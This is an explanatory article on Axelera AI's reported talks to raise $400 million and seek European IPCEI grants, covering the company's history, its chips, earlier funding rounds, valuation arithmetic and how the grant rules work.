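# Axelera AI's reported talks to raise $400 million

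## What was reported in November 2026, and what Axelera is

Axelera AI, a company in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, designs chips for running artificial intelligence (AI) models. On 24 November 2026 the news agency Bloomberg reported that Axelera was in talks to raise about $400 million to develop its chips further. Bloomberg also reported that the company was seeking several hundred million in grants through Important Projects of Common European Interest (IPCEI), a scheme that lets European Union (EU) states subsidise strategic cross-border projects once the European Commission approves. Axelera has confirmed the talks but not the sum, and by 4 December it had announced no deal.

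### The report and Axelera's reply

Both figures come from people whom Bloomberg did not name. Dina (2026), in *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M*, relayed the figures on the day of the report and described the sources as familiar with the private talks. They may work for Axelera, a prospective investor or an adviser to either, and some may gain from publicity, since a large number in the press can attract more bidders. That is no reason to think the number false, but it may be the amount Axelera is asking for, which can differ from what investors have offered.

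Axelera confirmed that talks were under way but gave no amount or timeline, according to IO+'s *Axelera AI in talks to raise $400 million more* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology news site. The company said that investors' interest reflected its commercial growth. IO+ added that the talks might not end in a deal and that the application for European money was also unfinished.

A similar leak preceded Axelera's last large round. In August 2025, Bloomberg's *Samsung-Backed Chipmaker Axelera AI Looks to Raise €150 Million* (2025) cited unnamed people who said that the company wanted more than €150 million, then about $175 million, and planned to close the round by the end of the year. A spokesperson confirmed only that Axelera was raising funds. In February 2026 the company announced more than $250 million. If that round grew out of the August talks, as the dates suggest, the leak was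 right that Axelera was raising money, but the amount it gave was too low and the closing date too early. One precedent cannot establish how the present talks will end, but it is a reason to think the $400 million figure may still rise or fall.

Several terms of the proposed round remain undisclosed:

- the valuation, meaning the price that investors and the company agree to put on the whole business;
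- the lead investor, who normally negotiates the terms on behalf of the others;
- the split between shares and loans;
- the closing date.

The valuation determines what share of the company the new investors would get. If they valued Axelera at a hypothetical $1 billion before investing, $400 million in new shares would raise its value to $1.4 billion and give them about 29% of it. At a hypothetical $3 billion, the same investment would buy about 12%. Tech Tour's *Fabrizio Del Maffeo*, an event organiser's profile of Axelera's chief executive, places the company in "unicorn territory" after the February round, meaning a value of at least $1 billion. That description is only a rough guide to what Axelera was worth in February, and it is less reliable still for what investors would pay now.

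### Shares, loans and grants

The split between shares and loans matters because Axelera combines different kinds of money in its funding total. In February it said it had raised more than $450 million since 2021 "in equity, grants and venture debt". Equity is money investors give in return for shares. The company never has to pay it back, but the existing owners end up with a smaller part of the business. Venture debt is a loan to a young company, usually one without the steady profits an ordinary bank would want. The owners keep more of the business, but the company has to make repayments whether or not its chips sell.

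A grant is public money for a particular project, which the company keeps if it meets the conditions. The headline sum can be a maximum. For example, Axelera may receive less than €61.6 million from the European grant for its data-centre chip, which the company announced in University of Bristol's *Axelera AI Secures up to €61.6 Million Grant*. A round of $400 million in shares would leave the company in a different position from one that mixed shares with loans, even though both could appear under the same headline. The IPCEI money would be additional in either case.

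Secondary reports disagree about the currency of the IPCEI grants. Dina reported hundreds of millions of dollars, and IO+ several hundred million dollars. *荷兰AI芯片公司Axelera洽谈融资4亿美元，并寻求数亿欧元欧盟补贴* (2026), a brief from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面), gives several hundred million euros. Euros would be the natural unit for a European subsidy, and a news agency writing for American readers may well have converted them. The choice of currency adds little to the uncertainty, because €300 million comes to $350 million at the rate Bloomberg used in August 2025, a gap of about a sixth, and "several hundred million" is much less precise than that.

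### The days after the report

Axelera's main public news in the following ten days was a server, which it announced on 3 December with SiPearl, a French processor designer. The server combines SiPearl's main processor with four Axelera chips. Peddie (2026), in *Europe builds its own AI server*, reported that the two companies would deliver the first systems within days and sell the machine more widely from 2027. They presented it in Paris at a technology summit that the French president and the Dutch prime minister had co-chaired the day before. The setting suited a company that was applying for European public money, but the announcement does not link the server to the grants or to the private round.

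*Axelera opens its AI processor architecture* (Peddie, 2026), published on the same date, began its account of the company's financing with the $250 million of February 2026. By 4 December, no news had appeared of a new investor, a signed term sheet or a decision from Brussels.

### Where the company came from

Work on Axelera's technology began inside Bitfury, before Axelera incorporated in July 2021. Bitfury, founded in 2011, became known for Bitcoin infrastructure and designs its own chips for it. Val Vavilov, who runs Bitfury, said in Axelera's February announcement that Axelera was "created and incubated within Bitfury" before it became a standalone business. Bitfury is still a shareholder and invested in the February round.

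Imec's launch announcement, *Dutch AI Semiconductor Startup Axelera AI Launches With $12 Million Seed Round*, credits both Bitfury and imec with incubating the company. Imec is a nanoelectronics research centre in Leuven, Belgium, and had more than 5,000 staff at the time. Axelera AI says the joint work on a computing architecture started in early 2020, more than a year before the company legally existed.

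Fabrizio Del Maffeo, Axelera's chief executive, told imec in 2022 that it was a shareholder in Axelera, a technology partner and a service provider. The investment fund imec.xpand put money into the company. Imec's engineers checked the technology, which helped Axelera approach other investors, and imec's chip-development division, IC-Link, supplied design, packaging and testing services. Imec's praise for Axelera therefore comes from a part-owner and supplier.

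Del Maffeo founded Axelera with Evangelos Eleftheriou, its chief technology officer. Del Maffeo, a telecommunications engineer by training, had been head of artificial intelligence at Bitfury. Before that, he was sales director for several regions of Europe at Advantech, a maker of industrial computers, and then managing director of the European arm of AAEON, a similar business within the Asus group. Verve Ventures, one of Axelera's investors, says Eleftheriou spent more than 35 years at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, has over 160 patents and was named an IBM Fellow, the highest distinction IBM gives a scientist or engineer.

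The two founders recruited a core team from Bitfury's AI group, imec, IBM's Zurich laboratory, the university ETH Zurich, Google and Qualcomm, according to Del Maffeo in *CEO Interview* (Nenni, 2025). The company launched with a little over 20 senior engineers and developers, headquarters in Eindhoven, and research offices in Leuven and Zurich. It had more than 70 employees by September 2022 and more than 190 by January 2025.

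Speed was part of Axelera's pitch to investors from the start. In December 2021, five months after its founding, the company taped out a small test chip, Thetis Core, meaning it sent the finished design off for manufacture. Del Maffeo told imec that a young hardware company needs more than a good idea to convince investors, and that having a working device so early showed the team could execute. In Del Maffeo's experience, start-ups run out of time more often than money.

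### A chip company without a factory

Axelera is fabless, meaning it designs chips and pays other firms to manufacture them. This is usual for a young chip company, because a modern chip factory costs many billions of dollars, far more than the sums in these talks. A fabless company spends its money on engineers, design software, test runs, finished chips from the manufacturer and the programs customers need to use them. It still has large expenses before its first sale, because it must pay in advance for the design and first production run of each new generation.

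Axelera AI names two manufacturing partners, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. On Axelera's product page *Europa AIPU*, a Samsung executive says that Samsung makes Axelera's design on its 5-nanometre process, a label for one generation of manufacturing technology. Samsung also owns shares in Axelera through its venture arm, Samsung Catalyst Fund.

Axelera presents its product, in Dina's words, as "Europe's first fully homegrown AI acceleration platform", and that is a large part of its appeal to European governments. The description fits the design work, the software and the ownership of the plans, but given these partners, it fits the manufacturing less well. Peddie makes the same distinction about the server with SiPearl. Control over the design and the product plans stays in Europe, but SiPearl's processor uses core designs from the British firm Arm and is made at a TSMC plant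 in Taiwan, so Peddie advises buyers to look at the supply chain behind the design.

### Inference, and the edge

Axelera's chips do inference, which means running an AI model that has already been trained. For example, a factory might use a model to detect scratches on metal parts. During training, a computer runs the model on thousands of pictures of good and bad parts and compares its answers with the correct ones. After each batch, the computer slightly changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. Once the answers are good enough, training ends and the weights stay fixed. Inference then happens on the production line, where a camera photographs each part and the chip combines the picture's values with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to determine whether the part is scratched.

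A chip that only does inference can be simpler than one that also trains. Training has to keep the intermediate results of each calculation in memory to work out how to change the weights, and it often spreads one job over thousands of chips with very fast links between them. An inference chip can do without much of this, which saves money and power. Axelera AI is betting that demand will shift toward inference. Jonathan Ballon, its chairman, argued in February that the computing needed to run models would far outgrow that needed to train them. The company added that inference costs 15 times as much as training over the life of a model. It took that ratio from an article about a market shift "everyone is missing", and the announcement contains no calculation to support it. It is plausible that inference costs more than training for any model with many users, but the exact multiple depends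 on how heavily people use the model.

Edge computing means processing data on or near the device that gathers it. TNW's *Samsung backs ‘world’s most powerful’ AI chip for edge devices* (2024) describes edge AI as models that run inside devices such as robots and drones, without a link to the cloud. The alternative is to send the data to servers in a data centre, which may be hundreds of kilometres away, and wait for the answer. Processing the data locally keeps footage private, saves the cost of sending it, and lets a robot keep working when the connection fails.

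Power and cooling are also strictly limited at the edge. Del Maffeo told Nenni that cloud hardware can rely on water cooling and large power supplies, whereas a typical job on Axelera's chips needs only a few watts. A data-centre machine may serve many people at once and hold a language model far too large for a camera, and buyers compare every newcomer with Nvidia, the dominant supplier. Axelera began at the edge and has moved towards the data centre with each generation of chip.

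### The three generations

Metis, the first chip, runs mainly vision models in edge equipment such as security cameras, robots and factory machines. Europa, the second, began shipping in September 2026 and takes the company into business servers and workstations, including selected Dell and Supermicro systems (Vels, 2026, *Axelera AI takes on Nvidia with its new Europa chip*). Titania, the third, is a design for running large language models in air-cooled data-centre racks. According to Peddie, production is planned to start in the third quarter of 2027.

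Axelera AI (2026) presented the Titania architecture on 12 November, twelve days before the Bloomberg report. Since Metis and Europa are already on sale, much of any money for "developing its chips further" would presumably go to Titania. Neither Axelera nor Bloomberg's sources, as other outlets relayed them, have said how the company would divide the money.

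## Earlier funding rounds, and what another $400 million would mean

The proposed round would be Axelera's fifth since 2021 and its largest. Start-ups usually raise money in stages, starting with a small seed round, then a Series A, a Series B and so on. If the business is doing well, each group of investors pays more per share than the one before.

Axelera has tended to raise money shortly before a new product. It closed its Series B in June 2024, when it expected Metis to enter full production later that year, according to University of Bristol's *Axelera AI raises $68 million Series B funding*. Sterling reported in *European AI chip startup Axelera raises additional $250 million* that the company would use the money it raised in February 2026 to expand manufacturing of Europa, which it then planned to launch before June. A new round this winter or next spring would fit this pattern, because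 Titania is due to enter production in the third quarter of 2027.

Axelera's first funding rounds paid for a much smaller business. The funding timeline in IO+'s news article *Bloomberg* (2025) begins with seed money from Bitfury, imec and the Dutch venture capital firm Innovation Industries. Axelera had opened an office in Silicon Valley by May 2023, when it extended its Series A, according to RISC-V International's *Axelera AI increases its Series A funding round to $50m*. Axelera AI (2023) reported close to 100 requests for product samples at that point.

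| Date | Funding | Amount | Investors or funders | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Seed | $12 million | Bitfury, imec, Innovation Industries | IO+ |
| October 2022 | Series A | $27 million | Innovation Industries and others | IO+ |
| May 2023 | Series A extension | $23 million, for a total of $50 million | CDP Venture Capital, Verve Ventures, Fractionelera, Innovation Industries | RISC-V International |
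| June 2024 | Series B | $68 million | Invest-NL, European Innovation Council Fund, Samsung Catalyst Fund, Innovation Industries and others | University of Bristol |
| March 2025 | Grant for Titania | Up to €61.6 million (about $66 million) | European Union programme and member states | University of Bristol |
| February 2026 | Series C | More than $250 million | Innovation Industries (lead), BlackRock, SiteGround Capital and existing investors | Axelera AI |

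The label "Series C" comes from Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised Bitfury on the deal. Axelera did not give the round a series letter in its announcement.

Innovation Industries has invested since the seed round, became the largest investor in 2023 and led the round in February 2026. Axelera named two new investors in that round, the American asset manager BlackRock and SiteGround Capital, but neither led it. A lead investor that already owns shares knows the company well, but it also gains on paper from a high price. If a new investor led the next round, the price would therefore be better evidence of what the wider market thinks Axelera is worth.

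Nine months is a short gap between large rounds, but chief executive Del Maffeo had told Vels (2026), in *‘We are here to stay’*, that "this won't be our last round." Del Maffeo rejects the common advice that founders should make their money last, and prefers to spend it quickly so that the product reaches customers early. Large sums also help with sales because, in Del Maffeo's experience, big European companies hesitate to buy from a start-up that might disappear. Raising money again so soon is therefore not necessarily a sign of trouble. Axelera has not said how much of the February money it has left, so it is hard to tell how urgently it needs more.

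A $400 million round would be 1.6 times the size of the last one. At February's exchange rate, it would be about €338 million, close to the €330 million that Nearfield Instruments, a Rotterdam supplier to the chip industry, raised in June 2026. Invest-NL (2026), the Dutch state's investment company, called Nearfield's round the largest deep tech investment ever in the Netherlands.

### How the total reaches $450 million

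Dina calculates that another $400 million would bring Axelera's total funding to about $850 million. The calculation uses the company's figure of more than $450 million, which is hard to reproduce from the separate announcements. In June 2024 Axelera put its total at $120 million. Adding the $66 million grant from 2025 and the $250 million February round brings that to $436 million.

Exchange rates probably account for the gap. Axelera had raised more than €111 million by June 2024, according to *Axelera AI*, Invest-NL's page about its investment. The grant is worth up to €61.6 million, and the February round brought in €211 million. NL Times' *Eindhoven’s Axelera AI raises €211 million for energy-efficient AI chips* (2026) gives that round in both euros and dollars, which implies a rate of about $1.185 to the euro. The three amounts come to about €384 million, or $455 million at that rate,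 just above the total Axelera announced.

However, a different set of figures gives the same total, so the match does not prove that Axelera calculated it this way. *Axelera AI*, an entry in a start-up database on the Spanish government website startups.one.gob.es, lists a $6.7 million loan and a €2.5 million grant alongside the seed, Series A and Series B rounds. Those three rounds alone come to $130 million, $10 million more than the total Axelera gave in June 2024. Adding the loan, both grants and the February round again gives about $455 million. The $10 million difference is unexplained, but the $50 million for the Series A may already have included most of the seed money.

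The makeup of the February round is also unclear. Axelera announced it as an investment and listed the investors, but Invest-NL's *Large funding round for AI semiconductor company Axelera AI* (2026) says it consisted of equity, debt and grants. Neither organisation has published the split. If those grants included the 2025 grant for Titania, both calculations above count that grant twice. The total would then be less than $400 million, unless Axelera had also raised money it has not announced.

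The mix of equity, debt and grants matters when comparing Axelera with other companies. Sifted's *AI chip startup Axelera AI raises $250m to take on Nvidia* (2026) ranks Axelera among Europe's best-funded chip start-ups based on its $450 million total. According to the published figures, share sales raised at most about $380 million of that, with $130 million before 2025 and $250 million in February. The true amount is lower because part of the February money was debt and grants.

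### The August 2025 talks and their outcome

The February round is the one direct precedent for the present talks. Bloomberg reported on that round in August 2025, when the company was talking to existing and new investors and aimed to raise more than €150 million by the end of the year. Bloomberg's unnamed sources warned that the plans could change, and the valuation was unclear.

Axelera announced the round on 24 February 2026, six months after the report. It totaled €211 million, about 40% more than the sum Bloomberg had given. Some of the difference may come from how the money was counted, since the August figure was a minimum and the February figure included debt and grants. Debt and grants could make up much of the excess if the August sources were counting only money from investors.

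At least part of the round seems to have been in place by the end of 2025, as Bloomberg's sources had expected in August, even though Axelera didn't announce it until February. Invest-NL dates its own €20 million investment to December 2025. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), breaks down its 2025 commitments to Axelera into a €12.5 million loan and €7.5 million in shares, but the list of its holdings at the end of that year shows only shares in Axelera. The loan had most likely turned into shares by then, as loans from investors often do when a start-up completes a new round.

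This precedent makes the new report somewhat more credible, but one success is weak evidence of the odds, because it could easily have happened even if most such talks fail. Conditions have also changed, as AI shares fell sharply in the weeks before the November report. If the new talks took as long after the leak as the last ones did, Axelera would announce a deal at the end of May 2027. That is only a rough guide, since the two reports may have appeared at different stages of the negotiations.

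### From first talks to closing

"In talks" can describe anything from a first meeting to a deal that lawyers are about to finish. A company usually begins a private round by presenting to selected investors. Interested investors get access to a data room, a secure online collection of the company's accounts, contracts and technical documents. One of them, the lead investor, then offers a term sheet, a short document that sets out the price and main conditions. Most of a term sheet isn't binding, but it usually does bind the parties to keep the terms secret and bars the company from looking for a better offer for a period, often several weeks.

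The investor then does due diligence, checking what the company has told it. For a chip company, engineers may test the current product and examine the design of the next one. Accountants look at sales and cash, and lawyers check who owns the patents. Investors also tend to call customers. Meanwhile, the company and the lead investor look for others to fill the rest of the round.

The deal becomes binding when the parties sign the investment contracts. At closing, the investors transfer the money and the company issues the shares. A large round may have several closings, with later investors joining on the same terms. Investors can also pay in instalments tied to milestones. For Axelera, one milestone might be the tape-out of Titania.

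Until the contracts are signed, either side can usually walk away. They may disagree about the price, or investors may find during due diligence that a chip is late or that orders are weaker than the company suggested. A fall in the stock market can also make an agreed price look too high, because investors compare a start-up with listed companies in the same business. If the lead investor withdraws, others often follow.

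A round can also grow if investors offer more than the company asked for, as Axelera says happened with its Series B, or shrink if the company cannot find enough investors. Sometimes the whole plan changes, as it did for the American AI chip company SambaNova. It had discussed selling itself to Intel, but after those talks stalled, it began looking for $300 million to $500 million from investors instead, according to Bloomberg's *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall* (2026).

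### What share of Axelera $400 million would buy

A simple formula gives the share of a company that new investors receive:

share sold = amount raised ÷ post-money valuation

A company's post-money valuation is its pre-money valuation, the agreed value before the investment, plus the amount raised. For example, Bloomberg's *Cerebras in Discussions to Raise Funds at $22 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Cerebras, an American AI chip company, was seeking about $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $22 billion. The new investors would have received 1/23 of the company, or about 4.3%.

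No valuation of Axelera is public, so the same calculation needs hypothetical values. If the whole $400 million went into new shares, the results would be:

| Pre-money valuation (hypothetical) | Post-money valuation | Share sold to new investors | What an existing 10% stake becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.4 billion | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| $2 billion | $2.4 billion | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| $4 billion | $4.4 billion | 9.1% | 9.1% |

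The last column shows dilution, the fall in an existing owner's percentage stake when a company issues new shares. The stake keeps its value if the company sells those shares at a fair price. At a pre-money valuation of $2 billion, a 10% stake is worth $200 million. After the company raises $400 million, that stake becomes 8.3% of a $2.4 billion company, which is still worth $200 million. The owner loses if the company sells the new shares too cheaply or wastes the money.

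If $100 million of the $400 million were a loan, investors would put only $300 million into shares. At the same $2 billion pre-money valuation, they would receive 13% of the company instead of 16.7%. The February round included debt, so a mix of debt and shares is quite possible this time.

The available hints suggest that Axelera was worth around $1 billion after the February round. The EIC Scaling Club, an EU-funded programme for fast-growing technology companies, called that round a "near-unicorn" moment, which would put Axelera just below $1 billion. Tech Tour, which helps to run the programme, placed the company in unicorn territory. Neither gave a figure. If both are roughly right, the $1 billion row in the table would mean that the valuation has hardly changed since February, and the $2 billion row would mean that it has doubled in nine months. A pre-money valuation below February's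 post-money valuation would usually mean a "down round", in which new investors pay less per share than earlier investors did. Companies try to avoid this because it reduces the value of earlier stakes and can worry customers and staff.

Axelera could publish its valuation if it closes the round, as Nearfield did in June 2026 when it announced a value of more than €1 billion. But a published valuation can overstate what ordinary shares are worth if it applies the price of preferred shares to every share in the company. Investors in large private rounds usually receive preferred shares, which often entitle them to get their money back before the founders and staff if the company is sold for a low price.

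### The plan for a stock market listing

Del Maffeo wants to hold an initial public offering (IPO), in which Axelera would sell shares to the public and list them on a stock exchange. This would give its existing investors a way to sell their shares. IO+'s *Axelera AI targets IPO within three to five years* (2026) reported the plan in October, based on an interview with the Japanese publication Gesher Times. Del Maffeo is aiming for a North American listing and thinks three years might be enough, but has not named an exchange or a date. In the same interview, Del Maffeo said Axelera could reach a market value of $100 billion to $200 billion within ten years.

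That target implies very fast growth. The $2 billion row in the table gives a hypothetical starting value of $2.4 billion. To reach $100 billion in ten years, the company's value would have to rise about 42-fold:

annual growth = (100 ÷ 2.4)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 45%

Reaching $200 billion would take growth of about 56% a year. At a steady 45%, the rate needed to reach $100 billion, the company would be worth about $7 billion after three years and $15 billion after five, the period in which Del Maffeo hopes to list it. Starting from $4.4 billion would lower the growth needed to reach $100 billion only to about 37% a year.

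An investment made now would grow more slowly than the company's value, because Axelera would probably sell more shares along the way. Del Maffeo told Tech Tour that semiconductor companies take a very long time to become profitable, and an IPO normally involves issuing new shares. If later sales reduced the investor's share of the company by 40%, a rise from $2.4 billion to $100 billion would multiply the investment by 25, or about 38% a year. That would still be an exceptional return, but it depends on a target for which Del Maffeo has given no public calculation.

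## Public money: the European grants

The grants Axelera reportedly wants would come mainly from national budgets, although news reports tend to call them EU money. An IPCEI has no central European fund. National governments choose the projects and pay for them once the Commission has approved.

### How an IPCEI works

EU law generally forbids governments to favour particular companies with public money if doing so distorts competition and trade between member states. The Commission can make an exception under Article 107(3)(b) of the EU treaty for important projects of common European interest (IPCEIs), on conditions it set out in a 2021 communication. A company cannot set up an IPCEI on its own, and normally at least four countries have to take part, with projects that complement one another.

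Each government asks the European Commission to approve its own aid. The Commission's *Important Project of Common European Interest on Microelectronics/Communication Technologies (IPCEI ME/CT)*, the 2023 decision on the previous chip IPCEI, covers fourteen state-aid cases, one per country. Approval caps what a government may pay towards each project. The company still needs a national award before it receives any money.

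The Dutch economics ministry described the main tests in Staatscourant's *Uitvraag van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a notice in the official gazette inviting companies to register interest in a new chip IPCEI. A project must be highly innovative, carry considerable technical and financial risk, and be impossible, or possible only in a much reduced form, without public money. The company must also contribute significantly itself. The aid can support research, development and "first industrial deployment", the step from pilot production towards full-scale manufacturing. It cannot pay for ordinary mass production or compensate a company for normal business risk.

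The company also has to produce spillovers, meaning benefits for people and firms outside the project. It might publish research, license patents on fair terms or open its test equipment to universities and smaller businesses. For large projects in the 2023 scheme, the Commission added a claw-back, which makes a company return part of the aid if the project earns much more than forecast.

### The funding gap

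The funding gap limits how much aid a project can receive. It is the difference between what a project costs and what it should earn over its lifetime, with both sums converted into today's money. The conversion uses a discount rate, the yearly return a company needs to make the investment worthwhile. If a project has one cost now and one payment later, the calculation is:

funding gap = cost now − later cash ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

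The figures in this example are invented and aren't based on Axelera's accounts. Suppose a company spends €100 million on a new chip and expects €110 million back after five years. At a discount rate of 15%, that €110 million is worth €54.7 million today, so the project would lose €45.3 million in today's money. A government could pay up to €45.3 million to make the project worth doing, if enough of the costs were eligible.

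| Invented case | Cost now | Cash after five years | Discount rate | Value of that cash today | Funding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic forecast | €100 million | €110 million | 15% | €54.7 million | €45.3 million |
| Lower required return | €100 million | €110 million | 10% | €68.3 million | €31.7 million |
| Higher sales | €100 million | €150 million | 15% | €74.6 million | €25.4 million |

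The result depends heavily on the applicant's own forecasts. A company that predicts low sales, or claims to need a very high return, can justify a bigger grant. RVO, the Dutch enterprise agency, limits the return that applicants can claim to need in its application form, *Nationaal projectplan IPCEI AST* (2026). Applicants must use the average cost of capital for the whole company, without adding a premium for the project's risk, and must support their main assumptions with evidence. The claw-back gives some protection against forecasts that turn out to be too pessimistic. In the higher-sales case, for example, a grant based on the basic forecast would have been €19.9 million too large.

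### Which IPCEI Axelera could join

Axelera has not said which IPCEI it has applied to, and IO+ named neither the project nor the country handling it.

The likelier candidate is the IPCEI on Advanced Semiconductor Technologies (AST), which fifteen member states agreed to design in November 2024. AI chips and accelerators are one of its seven fields. RVO's *IPCEI on Advanced Semiconductor Technologies* (2025) describes that field in a way that suits Axelera well. Governments want to develop AI chips other than standard graphics processors (GPUs), including chips for the edge, and bring them into first industrial use. They do not want to compete on the most advanced manufacturing processes with GPUs, which dominate AI computing.

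An IPCEI on AI is also possible. The Dutch call for it, Staatscourant's *Uitvraag van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2026), covers data processing, cloud services, AI models and applications, but not chip design. In February 2026 the ministry had no money for Dutch projects in this scheme and did not know whether it would go ahead, though it had called the chip scheme very likely. RVO's *Q&A Interessepeiling IPCEI AI* (2026) describes links between the two schemes, so Axelera's chips could still be part of somebody else's AI project.

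The reported sum is harder to reconcile with the Dutch plans. The government had reserved €230 million for the chip IPCEI, subject to parliamentary approval. At least €30 million of that was for revolving support, such as loans, which left at most €200 million for grants to the whole Dutch industry. The ministry also intended to limit each direct participant to €50 million, however many projects it submitted. A Dutch grant at that limit would be smaller than Axelera's existing grant for Titania.

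Axelera may be applying in more than one country. RVO's *IPCEI AST project portfolio direct participant template* (2026) requires each legal entity in a group that wants aid for a separate project to submit its own project description, funding-gap calculation and competition assessment, so a Dutch company and its foreign subsidiaries could apply to different governments. Axelera has research teams in Belgium and Italy, and some other governments have far more to spend than the Dutch. GTAI's *Germany Selects 38 Projects for Chipmaking IPCEI* (2026) reports that Germany, which coordinates the scheme, selected 38 projects in March 2026 and plans to contribute more than €3 billion. That averages about €79 million per project.

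Alternatively, the figure given to Bloomberg may have been the cost of the whole project instead of the grant, or the Dutch government may have raised its limits since December 2025. An application in several countries fits the published rules best, but Axelera has not confirmed such an application.

Several hundred million would be a large award for a company of this size, even by European standards. In the previous chip IPCEI, fourteen governments could spend up to €8.1 billion on 56 companies, according to the Commission announcement carried by IEU Monitoring. That is a maximum of about €145 million per company on average, and the participants included large businesses such as ASML and NXP. The EU's new chip-design platform offers start-ups much less. Its largest grants are €16 million, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU launches €525M platform to back European chip design start-ups*.

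The rules also make it unlikely that the IPCEI money would pay for Titania's core development. The ministry excluded projects that had started before the company registered its interest, which it had to do by 2 February 2026. Axelera had announced Titania and its grant almost a year before that deadline. EU funding rules also prevent two grants from covering the same cost. Axelera could have proposed a later chip, or a separate project to bring its technology into industrial use.

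### How long the money could take

The previous chip IPCEI is the best guide to the timetable. Preparations began on 7 December 2020, when 19 governments signed a declaration, according to a Dutch government notice in the Staatscourant (2021). The Netherlands presented a budget in September 2021. It put forward six projects in April 2022 (Computable, *Nederland zet stevig in op prestigieus EU-chipproject*, 2022), and the Commission approved the scheme almost 14 months later, on 8 June 2023.

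Payment required further steps after the approval. Four months later, on 10 October, the government published a change to the Dutch subsidy rules (Staatscourant, 2023). It removed a budget condition for two types of project and raised the ceiling on spending for chips. The companies therefore probably received most of their money at least a year and a half after the Netherlands had put them forward.

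| Step | Previous chip IPCEI | Current chip IPCEI (AST) |
|---|---|---|
| Governments commit to a joint effort | December 2020 | November 2024 |
| Dutch budget | September 2021 | September 2025 |
| Dutch projects | Government put forward six in April 2022 | Companies registered interest by February 2026 |
| Commission approval | June 2023 | Pending |
| National awards | After approval in June 2023 | Planned for the first half of 2027 |

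The current scheme has moved at a similar pace. RVO had an application form ready by May 2026, and Finland accepted applications from 25 May to 31 July, according to Business Finland's *IPCEI AST (Advanced Semiconductor Technologies) funding call* (2026). The previous scheme took 30 months from the first declaration to the Commission's approval. At that speed, the Commission would approve the current one at the end of May 2027, one month before the deadline for the Dutch awards. The second half of 2027 looks more realistic.

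The Dutch subsidy scheme for IPCEIs expires on 23 December 2026. A government note proposed extending it by five years, after giving the lower house of parliament 30 days to consider the change. Without the extension, the ministry would need another legal basis for awards in 2027.

### The DARE grant for Titania

Axelera's existing grant for Titania, worth up to €61.6 million, comes from member states and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body through which the EU and participating countries buy and develop supercomputers. The grant is part of DARE (Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe), a project to design European processors for supercomputers and AI. RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. Companies can use it without buying a licence from a firm such as Arm.

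In *The Future of AI Inference*, Eleftheriou put DARE's total funding at €240 million, so Axelera could receive just over a quarter of it. The company planned to expand its research teams in the Netherlands, Italy and Belgium for the work, according to its announcement on the University of Bristol site.

A European research grant usually starts with an advance. The recipient then reports its spending at intervals, and the funders reimburse the costs they accept but keep back part of the money until the final report. In EuroHPC projects, the joint undertaking typically pays part of the grant, and national agencies pay the rest to participants from their own countries. Axelera will get less than the maximum grant if it spends less than planned or if the funders reject some of its costs. It has not published how much it has received.

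### Public bodies that own shares

Several of Axelera's shareholders also manage public money, but they invest it instead of giving it away. Four stand out:

- the European Innovation Council (EIC) Fund, which invests for the EU;
- Invest-NL, which belongs to the Dutch state;
- SFPIM, the investment company of the Belgian federal government;
- CDP Venture Capital, which invests with backing from the Italian state.

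The Commission generally treats a public fund's purchase of shares as normal business, not state aid, when the fund buys at the same time, at the same price and on the same terms as private investors. This explains how Invest-NL could join the February round without going through anything like the IPCEI process.

The EIC has used both methods. The European Innovation Council's *Congratulations to Axelera AI, securing more than €200 million funding* (2026) dates the agency's support to 2023, first through its Accelerator programme and then through a call named STEP Scale Up. The Accelerator can combine an investment with a grant of up to €2.5 million, the amount of the small grant listed in the Spanish start-up database. STEP Scale Up invests in shares. Its project with Axelera aims to expand the company and mass-produce its AI platform, according to the European Commission's *Axelera-FAST*.

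These holdings give some governments a double interest in the company. If the Dutch economics ministry awarded Axelera a grant, Invest-NL's stake could also rise in value. This makes the Commission's outside review more useful, although the double interest is not improper in itself.

### How public and private money affect each other

A private round could help Axelera get the grants. RVO asks applicants how much of their own money they will contribute, how much of it is already committed, and whether the subsidy would leave the project fully funded. An applicant with $400 million of new capital could answer much more convincingly than one still looking for investors. Companies in the previous chip IPCEI planned to invest €13.7 billion alongside the €8.1 billion of public money, or about €1.70 for every euro of aid. At that ratio, a private round worth €338 million would match about €200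 million in grants. The ratio is only an average across very different companies, but it shows the two reported sums are plausible together.

The grants could also reduce the number of shares Axelera has to sell in the private round. At the hypothetical pre-money valuation of $2 billion, raising another $59 million from investors (about €50 million, the Dutch limit) would increase their stake from 16.7% to 18.7%. Investors could make part of their payment depend on a grant decision, though there is no sign that anyone has proposed this to Axelera.

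The timing makes the grants a poor substitute for private capital. A decision may not come until late 2027, and public funders often reimburse costs rather than pay them in advance. Axelera would need cash for salaries and chip production in the meantime.

A company could raise $400 million and still claim that a project is impossible without public money, because the funding-gap test depends on whether the project would earn enough, not on how much money the company has. A rich company may sensibly refuse to spend €100 million on something worth €55 million. But a successful round would give officials reason to examine the claim closely, especially if Axelera had told investors that it would build the same product without the grant.

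### The argument over subsidies

Supporters of these subsidies mostly worry about dependence on foreign suppliers. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package of four measures on technological sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to develop and control important technology itself. According to a Dutch government assessment, the Commission was responding to geopolitical tension and to risky dependence on other countries for cloud services, AI and chips. The package included *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal to replace the EU's 2023 chip law. Katherina Reiche, Germany's economics minister, defended the new IPCEI on similar grounds, saying Europe had to become "faster, bolder and more independent".

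Some customers share this concern. SiPearl and Axelera are aiming their joint server at public institutions and companies with sovereignty requirements, according to Telecompaper's *SiPearl and Axelera to launch sovereign AI server*. A hospital or ministry might accept a slower machine to prevent a foreign government from cutting off its supply. But if many buyers will pay extra for that security, Axelera can earn the money from sales and needs a subsidy less.

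Spillovers are a separate economic argument for some public funding. A company that develops a new chip pays all the research costs, but competitors, suppliers and former employees also benefit from what it learns. Private investors therefore tend to spend less on research than would be best for society. This argument does not establish which company a government should fund. National interests can also limit how widely knowledge spreads. The IPCEI rules require companies to share knowledge across Europe, while RVO asks applicants how they will protect new intellectual property for the Netherlands.

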